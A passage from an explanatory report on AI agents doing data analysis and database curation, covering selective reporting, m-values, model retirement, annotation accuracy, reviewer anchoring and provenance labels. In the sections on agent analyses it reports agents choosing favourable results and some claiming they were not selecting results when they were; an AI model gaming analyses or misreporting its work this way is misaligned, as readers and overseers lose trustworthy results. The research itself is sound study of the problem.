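3. It chose one of the 100 as its main finding and wrote a script that reproduced that one alone.
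4. Another AI agent checked the script and repaired its statistics where necessary.
5. A reviewer based on another company's model, GPT-5.4, passed or failed the analysis.

Twenty agents with each persona worked on each question, producing 160 reports. On immigration, the human teams had estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two groups' estimates differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 points. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the difference between the human groups. Agents with opposing personas also disagreed on the other three questions.

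When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes, a smaller gap of 0.008 remained. That disagreement must have come from how the agents analysed the data.

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). To check its judgement, people with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI agent had produced them. Three people reviewed each one, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). Both the AI and human reviewers saw a summary of the method about as detailed as a journal article's, and had to decide whether the method contained an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate.

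These pass rates don't show that the analyses were good. The test was lenient, since choices the reviewer would not have made didn't count as errors, and step 4 had already repaired some faults. The human reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More importantly, the AI reviewer passed the two sides of each question at similar rates, so reviewing the final reports removed some bad analyses but not the effect of the persona.

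### What the logs showed

Each agent had to save all 100 specifications, so Miao and colleagues could see how the opposing conclusions developed. In the first round, the two personas got almost identical results on all four questions. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when each agent chose its main finding. The reported result favoured the persona's belief more than the average tenth-round result did.

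The agents' notes show how this could happen without obvious cheating. Two agents got nearly the same small, negative estimates for immigration, and each responded as a competent statistician might. The anti-immigration agent described the estimates as consistently negative, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and planned to adjust for this.

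Some choices also tended to favour one side. Specifications that counted all immigrants living in a country leaned towards a negative effect on welfare support, and those that counted new arrivals leaned towards a positive one. The odds of counting new arrivals were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

The final script doesn't show the analyses the agent rejected. It had to reproduce one specification, and the instructions banned comments in the code. Anyone who ran it would get the published number and could reasonably report that the result was reproducible. Saved code and data are enough to rerun the analysis, but a reader needs a record of the rejected analyses to see how the agent chose the one it reported.

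Even a complete log of one run can mislead. A run in this experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher could start twenty and archive only the one with the most convenient answer. Ruling that out would require a record of every run, which would be more convincing if the researcher couldn't edit it. The invented papers on Zenodo were similarly discovered through timestamps the depositor couldn't control.

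### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

If agents can produce thousands of reasonable analyses cheaply, a reader can ask how unusual the published one is among them. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", as the answer:

```
m = 2 × the smaller of:
        share of reasonable analyses with T ≤ t
        share of reasonable analyses with T ≥ t
```

Here *t* is the published result and *T* is the result of another reasonable analysis of the same data. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 such analyses give a result equal to or lower than the published one. That share, 2%, is smaller than the share with equal or higher results, so *m* is twice 2%, or 0.04. Doubling the share allows for unusually high results as well as unusually low ones, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

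An m-value measures how often another analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the one reported. It resembles a p-value, which measures how often new data, analyzed the same way, would give such a result if there were no real effect. A result can have both a tiny p-value and a small m-value, which means that it is highly significant but few other analyses would have produced it.

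Nobody has a list of all reasonable analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the share that gives each result with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing and neutral personas, save every specification, and discard those that fail the AI review. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 of more than 6,000 specifications, at a cost of about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The range of estimates across analyses was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, the margin of error a single analysis reports, so on this question the choice of analysis created much more uncertainty than the limited sample size.

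Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. One anti-immigration team reported a highly significant negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, which means that only about 66 of the agents' 4,392 analyses gave a result that low.

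The paper describes this pattern, with human results at the edges of the agents' range, as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But people may instead analyse data differently from agents, which would produce the same pattern. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried, and Gao and Xiao also found that agents overlooked a method popular with human analysts.

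An unusual analysis can be the best one, for instance if its author knows about a flaw in the data that the agents missed. A high m-value is little reason to trust a result if all the agents made the same mistake. So the m-value is more useful for deciding which results to examine closely than for deciding which are wrong.

The m-value also depends on the agents used to compute it. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with Codex and GPT-5.4, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This is good evidence that the choice between the original system and this one matters little, but different personas or review rules could still change the m-value. Anyone who publishes an m-value should therefore also publish the personas and review rules.

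### Replaying the agent

Running an agent again can reveal selection even when nobody saved the rejected analyses. To measure the problem, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, first gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A sound analysis chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

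To correct for this, Gunsilius and colleagues draw many smaller datasets from the original. They run the agent's saved code on each one to see where its chosen analysis looks as impressive as it did originally. Then they restart the agent on the smaller datasets with the same prompt and count how often it chooses that analysis again. The selection multiplier is the agent's rate of choosing the analysis on datasets where it looks that impressive, divided by its rate on all the smaller datasets.

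An agent that ignores the results has a multiplier of 1. Suppose instead that the multiplier is 2 and the reported p-value is 0.03. With no real effect, 3% of datasets would give a p-value that low. But the agent is twice as likely to report the analysis on those datasets as it is overall, so they make up 6% of the cases in which it reports the analysis. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

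GPT-6.1-Sol had a multiplier of nearly 2 on data from a famous minimum-wage study, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own searching but still had a multiplier of 2.42. Agents sometimes claimed they weren't selecting results when they were. A trace should therefore include both the agent's explanation and the results it saw before it chose.

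Replaying an analysis measures the agent's tendencies but can't recover what happened in the original run. The method also assumes that no one changed the instructions after seeing early results, though people often do. It requires the same model, tools and settings, so it stops working once the model is no longer available.

### Models that change or disappear

Companies regularly retire their models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Bertran and colleagues had used as an analyst and as their auditor less than a year earlier. An earlier version of that document listed Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the experiments by Miao and colleagues and by Gao and Xiao, as available until at least February 17, 2027. After a model is retired, researchers can still re-execute its analyses, but they can't regenerate them with the same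 agent.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that a third of the papers that used closed models, which only the company can run, depended on one that had since been retired. Only 14% of the mentions of major providers' models gave an exact version. Nearly a third were too vague to match to any dated version, often because they gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT". *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) found that retired models also hindered attempts to repeat experiments in software engineering.

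A provider can also replace the model behind a name, as in the example of the cached cell name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) adds that a provider may change how it delivers the same model, and that users see no sign of either change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test that researchers ran twice, two months apart, on a model named ChatGPT-5 both times. Between the two runs, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

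A good workflow log should record the exact model version, which makes unexpected changes between repeated runs less likely but may not prevent them. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o in which all eight runs in May 2026 showed an effect and all eight in June showed none. The paper concludes that only an unannounced update to the model could plausibly explain this. That may be right, but it is a single case, and a fault elsewhere in the experiment could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

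Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, avoid both problems. Two of the four models in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues are open-weight models from the Qwen3 family. A laboratory can archive the files and run the same model years later if it has powerful enough computers. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a laboratory may have to choose between the most capable agent and one that others can rerun.

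### Human analysts and tighter instructions

One reply to these experiments is that human analysts' results vary too, so AI agents have only made an old problem visible. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The study ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question and compared the results with those of 20 human teams. The estimates were broadly similar, and most analyses in each of the three groups found no significant effect.

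Alizadeh and colleagues also tried giving the agents an anti-immigration belief, and the average estimate barely changed. Differences between the experiments could explain why this seems to contradict Miao and colleagues. Miao and colleagues compared opposing beliefs, reminded the agents of their perspective in every round, and looked at the one result each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none and averaged all the estimates from each run. If a belief mainly affects which result an agent reports, an average over everything it tried would hide much of the effect.

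Another of their tests supports that explanation. When the prompt told Claude Code to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5. Ten of Claude Code's 20 ordinary reports quoted a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, compared with 2 of the 20 under the new prompt. A dated copy of the agent's plan, saved before it sees any results, would let a reader check whether it had set such a rule in advance.

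The spread comes at least partly from vague instructions. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them deviate where they saw a reason to. The new estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that written methods often omit details needed to reproduce results exactly. They asked two agents to reproduce 72 numbers from the paper that had started the immigration debate. With the original code, both agents matched the published estimates. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched a number exactly, although they got its direction and significance right about 70–80% of the time. The description left out four decisions about preparing the data, such as how to treat the value 999,996, which meant that a person had not stated their income. These decisions could change an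 agent's sample by up to about 1,000 people. The archived code specified all four.

Tighter instructions may do less to reduce selection. When Miao and colleagues told every agent which measures of immigration and welfare support to use, agents with opposing personas still reported different results. The agents could still choose the countries, the years and the type of model. A prompt that fixed those as well would leave an agent little to do except write the code.

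## Experiments on AI curation and on the people who check it

The experiments on immigration and trading data had no known correct answers, so they could measure how much the agents disagreed but not how often the agents were wrong. Curation is easier to score because experts have already annotated thousands of records by hand. In recent tests, machine-made annotations were sometimes much worse than the experts' and sometimes about as good, so readers cannot judge an annotation's quality from an "AI-generated" label alone.

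### Mouse strains and cell lines

Gemma is a database of public gene expression experiments annotated with standard terms, including terms for the mouse strain or cell line. Trained undergraduates add these terms by hand. In *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the descriptions of 9,390 experiments that Gemma's curators had already annotated, along with parts of the published paper where available. The model had to identify the strain or cell line used, choose the matching term and quote the text that supported its choice.

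| | Mouse strains | Cell lines |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 6,013 | 3,377 |
| Terms to choose from | 156 | 46,032 |
| Experiments annotated correctly | 77% | 59% |
| Experiments where curators had made an error | 230 | 17 |

Software accepted every GPT-4o answer that exactly matched Gemma's, and a curator examined the rest. That review found the 247 human errors, about 2.6% of all the experiments. The true number is probably higher, since nobody rechecked the exact matches and GPT-4o may have made some of the same mistakes as the curators.

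GPT-4o got about 29% of the experiments at least partly wrong, so on this task "made by a machine" did predict lower quality. The comparison favours the curators, because the answer key started from their own annotations, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Untidy source records caused trouble for both the curators and GPT-4o. At least 37% of the curators' errors involved inconsistent sources, such as a database record that gave the strain as FVB when the paper gave it as FVB/N. GPT-4o missed the common strain C57BL/6 in one experiment because the submitter had typed "C57/Bl6". It also tended to choose a more specific strain than the text supported.

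On random samples of 500 experiments per task, Rogic and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. When they ran Opus twice on 20 of the strain experiments, its accuracy changed by about five percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little. Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prefer the most general strain that fitted the evidence significantly reduced the errors of excessive detail.

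### Agents that matched human curators

*Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (Balhoff and Lapp, 2026) reports a much better result on a task that looks harder. Evolutionary biologists describe anatomy in phrases such as "maxillary tooth crown recurved". Curators translate each phrase into standard terms for a body part and its quality, and often have to combine several terms.

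Balhoff and Lapp had five AI agents, built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, repeat the annotation work from a 2018 benchmark. In that benchmark, three trained curators and an older language-processing program had annotated descriptions from seven studies of vertebrates. Each agent had the original papers, the curators' instruction guide, the ontologies and a script that rejected invalid terms.

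All five agents scored within the human range on nearly every measure and beat the older program on every measure. The three Claude agents did better than two of the human curators on three of the four measures and at least as well on the fourth. The most trained curator still had the best results overall. The two best agents cost roughly $0.26 and $0.43 per anatomical character, compared with an estimated $7 to $54 for a person.

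"Within the human range" is a loose standard, because it means within one standard deviation of the average of three people. The answer key could have favored either side. The original curators had agreed on it together, which may have helped their own scores. It had been public since 2018, so the models may have seen it in training. But the agents visibly looked up terms and compared definitions, which suggests that they weren't relying only on memory.

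### Agents that have to find the evidence

In both of those studies, somebody had already picked out the relevant papers. In *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find them itself. The benchmark gives the agent the name and a short description of a fruit fly gene, along with 16,898 papers to search. The agent has to report what the gene does, where in the body it is active and what other names researchers have used for it. The reference answers cover 100 genes and come from FlyBase, an expert-curated database.

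A system in which GPT-5 delegated the reading to subagents had the best average score, 57%. With the cheaper GPT-5-mini, the system found 54% of the genes' functions, 58% of the places where they were active and 57% of their other names. A version with no access to the papers scored 50%, 40% and 37%.

The 50% for gene functions shows how much of a well-known public database a model can reproduce, at least approximately, without reading anything. That makes the possible leak in Balhoff and Lapp's test more worrying. It also means a correct annotation isn't evidence that the agent found support for it in a paper.

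### Why the scores differ

Part of the difference comes from how hard the tasks are. Choosing among 156 mouse strains is easier than choosing among 46,032 cell lines, and reading a paper is easier than finding it.

A system's measured accuracy also depends on the annotations it is compared with. In *GOFlowLLM*, Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues (2026) tested a system that annotates papers about microRNAs, short RNA molecules that silence genes. For ten papers that people had annotated before 2022, the system reproduced the existing term three times. When curators reviewed those ten papers under current guidelines, they judged nine of the system's answers correct. The Gene Ontology had since introduced a more specific term, so the old annotations were still true but less precise than the new ones.

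Scoring rules can change the result just as much. Rogic and colleagues counted an experiment as correct only if every term was right. Balhoff and Lapp gave partial credit for related terms. One of their measures takes each term together with all the broader terms above it in the ontology, and calculates:

```
similarity = terms in both sets / terms in either set
```

Suppose the correct strain is C57BL/6 and a model answers C57BL/6J, a narrower strain within it. If the correct term and all the terms above it make a set of four, the set for the model's answer has those four plus one more. The similarity is 4/5, or 0.8, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would score the answer zero.

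Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit for functions and body parts, but they measured only recall, the share of known facts that the agent found. An agent could propose 30 functions for a gene with about eight known ones and lose no points for the wrong guesses. Measuring only recall makes sense if a curator will check the list, but a recall of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of the agent's statements were true.

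Acceptance rates are even harder to interpret. In *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease*, Niyonkuru, Caufield and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to extract 15,676 possible statements about treatments, and experts accepted 958 of them, or 6.1%. They designed the system to collect too much rather than too little. The experts also rejected statements that came from mouse studies or duplicated existing ones, though these may have been accurate.

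A more lenient test is whether the output helps a curator at all. In *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways*, Wu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had curators of Reactome, a database of biological pathways, try a language model on 19 genes from their current projects. The curators found the results good or acceptable for 11. The problems included some interactions that had no published paper behind them.

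| Study | The machine's task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogic and colleagues | Name the strain or cell line from a supplied description | Every term correct | 77% and 59% |
| Balhoff and Lapp | Translate anatomy into standard terms | Similarity to an agreed answer | Within the range of three curators |
| Zhang and colleagues | Search for papers and extract facts about a gene | Share of known facts found, mostly with partial credit | 57% at best |
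| Niyonkuru and colleagues | Extract treatments from abstracts | An expert added the statement to the database | 6.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Place genes in pathways | A curator found the output good or acceptable | 11 of 19 genes |

An "AI-generated" label would be accurate for the output of all five systems, but a reader could learn very little from it about how likely a particular annotation is to be right.

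### Flaws that less confident reviewers missed

If machine-made annotations vary this much in quality, the people who check them matter a lot. *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested how well experts judge definitions drafted by a language model. DRAGON-AI looks up similar terms in an ontology and gives them to the model as examples.

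Ontology editors and curators, at least two for each ontology, scored definitions of recently added terms from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "acceptable". They did not know whether a person or a model had written each definition. Human definitions averaged 4.07 for overall quality, and the best model's averaged 3.63.

Reviewers could also state how confident they were in each score. At the lowest confidence level, they rated the human and machine definitions about equally. The gap widened as confidence rose, with a correlation of 0.973. Toro and colleagues conclude that people who know a field less well are more likely to accept a definition that sounds right but has subtle faults. Some reviewers said they felt the AI was "gaslighting" them.

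That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from at most five points, one for each confidence level. The analysis also used the reviewers' own ratings of their confidence, which is not the same as expertise. An experienced curator of cell types might reasonably feel unsure about a food term. *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, a review, nevertheless describes the finding as showing that more experienced curators were better at spotting flaws.

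The models in this test are now old, and newer ones probably write better definitions. But the problem could remain if their mistakes are also harder to notice. A record marked only "reviewed by a curator" doesn't show whether the curator knew the subject well enough to catch such a mistake.

### Reasoning that a curator can check

GOFlowLLM gives reviewers more to work with. It follows a flowchart that the Gene Ontology's human curators already use for microRNA papers, and handles each question in the same way:

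1. The model reads the section of the paper most likely to contain the answer.
2. It writes out its reasoning, then answers yes or no. One question is whether a suitable laboratory test showed that the microRNA acts on the gene.
3. It selects a supporting passage. The software only lets it copy text that is really in the paper, so it can't invent a quotation.
4. The answer determines the next question, until the flowchart ends in one of three Gene Ontology terms or rules the paper out.

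Green and colleagues ran the system on 6,996 papers. In 58 hours it produced 2,538 annotations from 1,785 of them. Three experienced Gene Ontology curators and an RNA specialist reviewed the system's work. In a sample of 60 papers, they agreed with the chosen term in 52 (87%), the reasoning in 92% and the quoted evidence in 93%. Most of the errors came from misreading the results of one common laboratory test.

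Review took five to ten minutes per paper, compared with about 30 minutes for ordinary curation. In most cases, the model's reasoning was detailed enough for the curators to decide without opening the paper. However, the reasoning can include only what the model read. Some papers gave full details of an essential experiment only in supplementary files, which the system couldn't access, and a curator who relied on the reasoning could miss them too.

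The curators also saw the model's answer before they gave their own. No other group annotated the same papers unaided, so the study can't show whether the model's argument swayed them.

### How suggestions influence the people who check them

Seeing someone else's answer first can shift a person's judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, and chose the themes that applied. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

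In the main test, workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for the same excerpts. Among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The suggestions could have changed the findings of a study that used these labels. For example, the theme "basing decisions on data" was applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

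Anchoring also made the model look better than it was. GPT-4 scored 0.47 (1 is perfect) when the researchers judged it against the unaided workers, and 0.79 when they judged it against workers who had seen its suggestions.

The same problem could affect tests of scientific curation. GPT-4o's 77% for mouse strains includes 422 experiments that a curator accepted as correct after comparing its answer with Gemma's. Counting only exact matches would give 70%. Many of the curators' decisions were probably right, since a mismatch can be just a difference in wording, but they didn't make them independently of the model.

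Choosing themes is subjective, and even the unaided workers often disagreed, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test experts, who may be harder to influence.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

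The workers caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as an emission. The wrong name for cluster 17 is more like the last type, because "regulatory T cells" is a real cell type and only someone who knows how FOXP3 behaves would notice the mistake.

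The experiment also required half the workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. These workers rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Curation software often makes approving a suggestion easier than correcting it, since approving takes one click and correcting may require searching for the right term.

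### Whether an "AI" label changes the checking

Schroeder and colleagues also tested a label by showing one group the heading "Suggested tags" and another "Suggested tags from AI". Both groups took about 78 seconds per excerpt, rated the suggestions as similarly helpful and adopted them at rates within the 81–87% range. In this case, the AI label did not make people noticeably more careful or less trusting.

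A label did change behaviour in an experiment with software professionals. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 participants as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all of the code, but labels attributed some parts to a fictional AI tool. Other participants saw the same parts without the label, so differences in the code couldn't explain the result.

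The participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, although reviewers who read more closely usually make shorter jumps. Khojah and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants spent more time on labelled code but didn't read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful. The labelled parts were also highlighted on the screen, which could have attracted attention by itself.

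The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Some treated it as a specification and checked the code against it, which they couldn't have done with a bare "AI" tag.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) measured how well developers found and fixed faults in code written by a language model. Developers often didn't recognise the code's origin unless somebody told them. Those who knew searched more and did better at both tasks.

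Among workers in the emissions experiment who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more negative attitudes toward AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues didn't assign these attitudes at random, so the result doesn't show that a warning label would make other people more accurate. Every worker also knew that the suggestions came from AI, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of telling them.

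| Experiment | Participants | What differed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro and colleagues | Ontology editors and curators | Human or machine author, which reviewers couldn't see | Scores of 4.07 and 3.63, with a wider gap among confident ratings |
| Green and colleagues | Four expert curators | No comparison group | Agreed with 52 of 60 annotations |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 crowdworkers | Suggestions, with or without an "AI" label | Overlap rose from 40% to 81–87%, whether or not there was a label |
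| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers | Effort of correcting, early errors and a bonus | More missed errors when correcting took effort |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 software professionals | An "AI" label on human code | Up to 60% more viewing time |
| *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* | Software developers | Knowing that AI wrote the code | Better checking and repair |

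Only the first two studies involved experts who curate scientific data, and neither varied the label. The effect of an "AI-generated" tag on scientists who check a dataset is therefore still unknown.

### What a useful label contains

GOFlowLLM's results show what a bare tag leaves out. The website RNAcentral hosts them with a clear mark that a language model extracted them, and the mark is the same for all of them. But the 60 papers that the curators checked reveal large differences between the three terms:

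| Term the system chose | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|
| Gene silencing, mechanism not specified | 8 of 8 |
| Silencing by blocking translation | 5 of 10 |
| Silencing by destabilising the messenger RNA | 39 of 42 |

Annotations for blocked translation made up a sixth of the sample but contained five of its eight errors. If the whole collection follows the same pattern, about 300 of the 1,785 papers have this type of annotation. Checking them at five to ten minutes each would take 25 to 50 hours and find roughly 60% of the errors, while checking 300 papers at random would find about 17%. These estimates are based on only eight errors, so the real advantage could be much smaller or larger, but a curator with limited time should still start with blocked translation.

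A curator can only make that choice if the label identifies the method, because the accuracy figures apply to GOFlowLLM and not to language models in general. A fuller label for one of these annotations might contain:

```
statement:  this microRNA silences this gene by blocking translation
method:     GOFlowLLM, microRNA flowchart
model:      QwQ-32B, 8-bit version
evidence:   a passage copied from the paper, with its location
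review:     none
```

The method should include the version of the prompt or flowchart as well as the model. Adding one sentence to the prompt significantly reduced a common error in the mouse strain test. In FlyAOC, GPT-5 averaged 57% and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 25% in the same system. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that the model and the wording of the prompt can change how often a concept appears in the annotations and what it means in practice. The usual accuracy measures failed to detect this bias, so the version matters even when the overall score is good.

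A quotation lets a checker test the statement it supports. In one of the mouse experiments, GPT-4o gave the strain as FVB/NJ, but the passage it quoted mentioned only FVB, so a curator could quickly see the mistake. Rogic and colleagues checked quotations from four models against the source texts and found that over 98% matched, ignoring differences in punctuation and spacing. A genuine quotation can still be the wrong evidence, as it was for a few of GOFlowLLM's annotations, and it doesn't show whether a result elsewhere in the paper contradicts it.

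Review status, which InterPro already shows for its AI-written entries, lets a checker see which entries nobody has reviewed yet. The experiments on anchoring suggest that the status should also record whether the reviewer saw the machine's answer before reaching their own and whether they opened the source.

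## Finding and correcting faulty records with the help of labels

Reviewers miss some errors, so databases also need a way to correct records that people already use. A correction takes five steps:

1. Somebody notices a wrong annotation and works out what produced it.
2. The database's staff look for everything else from the same source, since a faulty model or rule has probably made the mistake more than once.
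3. They look for annotations and conclusions that rest on the faulty ones, using a forward query if the links exist.
4. They withdraw the faulty annotations or recompute them with a better method.
5. They tell anyone who has a copy which records changed and why.

Labels do little to help people find faulty records, and detection often depends on outsiders. UniProt has a form for researchers to report entries that need updating. Bateman and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the form had brought in 3,967 submissions and led to updates for 3,504 proteins, in a database of about 246 million. Labels are much more useful once somebody has found a fault and wants to know how many records it affects.

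### A faulty model version

Suppose a protein database holds 50,000 annotations. Curators wrote 40,000 of them, and three versions of a language model wrote the other 10,000, including 1,200 by version 2. A user reports a wrong annotation, and the staff discover that version 2 confuses two families of enzymes. It got 360 of its 1,200 annotations wrong, but the staff don't know that number yet. Rechecking an annotation takes five minutes.

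| What the label gives | Annotations to recheck | Time | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its version | 1,200 | 100 hours | 30% |
| Only "AI" | 10,000 | 833 hours | 3.6% |
| Nothing | 50,000 | 4,167 hours | 0.7% |

One curator could finish the shortest search in about three weeks. The longest would take more than two years, so in practice nobody would do it.

A date can substitute for a version number. If the database used version 2 only in April, and the model wrote 1,500 annotations that month, the staff would recheck those. Dates also help when a provider changes a model without renaming it.

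The search for version 2 finds all 1,200 annotations only if they keep their label after a human approves them. If a curator had approved 200 of them and the software had changed their labels to "manual", the search would return only 1,000. If the curator had also caught none of the errors, about 60 incorrect annotations would stay in the database with a label that makes them look more reliable.

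Now suppose a second database has copied 4,000 of the model's annotations, including 480 from version 2. The work it faces depends on what it copied along with them:

| What the second database kept | Annotations to recheck |
|---|---|
| The model's version | 480 |
| The identifier of each original record | 480, if the first database publishes a list of the 1,200 |
| Only "AI" | 4,000 |
| Only the text of the annotation | Its whole collection |

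An identifier works as well as a version number here, and it doesn't require the second database to interpret the first one's labels.

The second database may also have used its 480 copies to annotate 900 similar proteins. It would label these "sequence similarity", which is accurate but doesn't mention the language model, so a search for version 2 would miss all 900. The staff could find them if each annotation linked to the record it came from. Otherwise, they could delete the 480 copies and run the similarity search again.

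Withdrawing all 1,200 annotations at once would protect users immediately but also remove 840 correct ones. A reasonable compromise is to put a warning on all 1,200 on the first day and remove it from each one as a curator clears it.

### Recomputing everything

UniProt mostly avoids this kind of search by replacing its automatic annotations at every release. *UniRule* (MacDougall, Volynkin and colleagues, 2020) describes this process for the rules that UniProt's curators write. Software tests every unreviewed protein against every rule, using the latest version of both. In release 2020_01, it applied 6,496 rules to about 180 million proteins in an hour and a half on 100 processor cores, producing 722 million annotations on 53 million proteins. At that speed, recomputing everything is easier than working out which annotations a change affects.

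Before each release, statistical checks look for faulty rules. A rule may depend on a protein family signature that its makers have since revised, or the reviewed proteins it is based on may no longer be consistent with one another. Curators then change the rule or update the reviewed proteins. If neither works, they remove the rule from production, and its annotations should be gone from the next release.

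Each annotation that a rule adds to UniProt includes the rule's identifier. Someone who copied the data years ago can use it to find annotations from a withdrawn rule, if the copy kept the identifiers. Each rule's web page links to the reviewed proteins the rule was derived from and the unreviewed ones it annotates.

The identifiers also let UniProt measure how well its rules work. MacDougall and colleagues looked at releases from 2014 to 2019 and found 3,575 proteins that a rule had annotated in one release and a curator had reviewed by the next. Nearly all the rules' annotations agreed with the curators', although the curators may have seen the automatic annotations first.

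ARBA, the system that learns its own rules from reviewed proteins, follows the same cycle. UniProt (2020) explains that ARBA recalculates its annotations for every release. ARBA replaced an older system, SAAS, in August 2020, so an old copy of an annotation citing a SAAS rule would be easy to recognise as out of date.

Corrections made by recomputing have to wait for the next release. UniProt was publishing a release every eight weeks in 2024, according to Blum and colleagues, so a fault found the day after a release could stay online for almost two months.

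### What happened to the ProtNLM names

The history of ProtNLM's names is harder to follow because UniProt didn't replace them all at once. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022) describes an update in release 2022_05 that replaced the single model with a group of models. Some of the new models also took the organism into account, which made them less likely to give a virus protein's name to an animal protein. UniProt renamed a protein only if the new prediction had a higher score than the old one.

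After that update, the label "ProtNLM" covered names from both systems. A wrong name also had a good chance of remaining if the old model had been confident about it. A user would have to compare releases to find all the names left over from the old model, as in the invented case when the label gives only "AI".

The number of ProtNLM names has fallen a long way since the launch:

| Source | When | Proteins with a ProtNLM name |
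|---|---|---|
| EMBL's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* | At launch | Over 40 million |
| MaizeGDB | Release 2022_04 | About 49 million |
| Wu (2024), in *UniProt Knowledgebase to Enable AI/ML Readiness and Applications* | Release 2024_01 | 28,972,944 |
| Bateman and colleagues | Release 2024_04 | Over 28 million |

Nearly all of the fall had happened by release 2024_01. Wu reports that a better algorithm and cleaner training names had improved the predictions, but doesn't link this to the lower count. The totals alone don't show how many of the 20 million missing names were errors.

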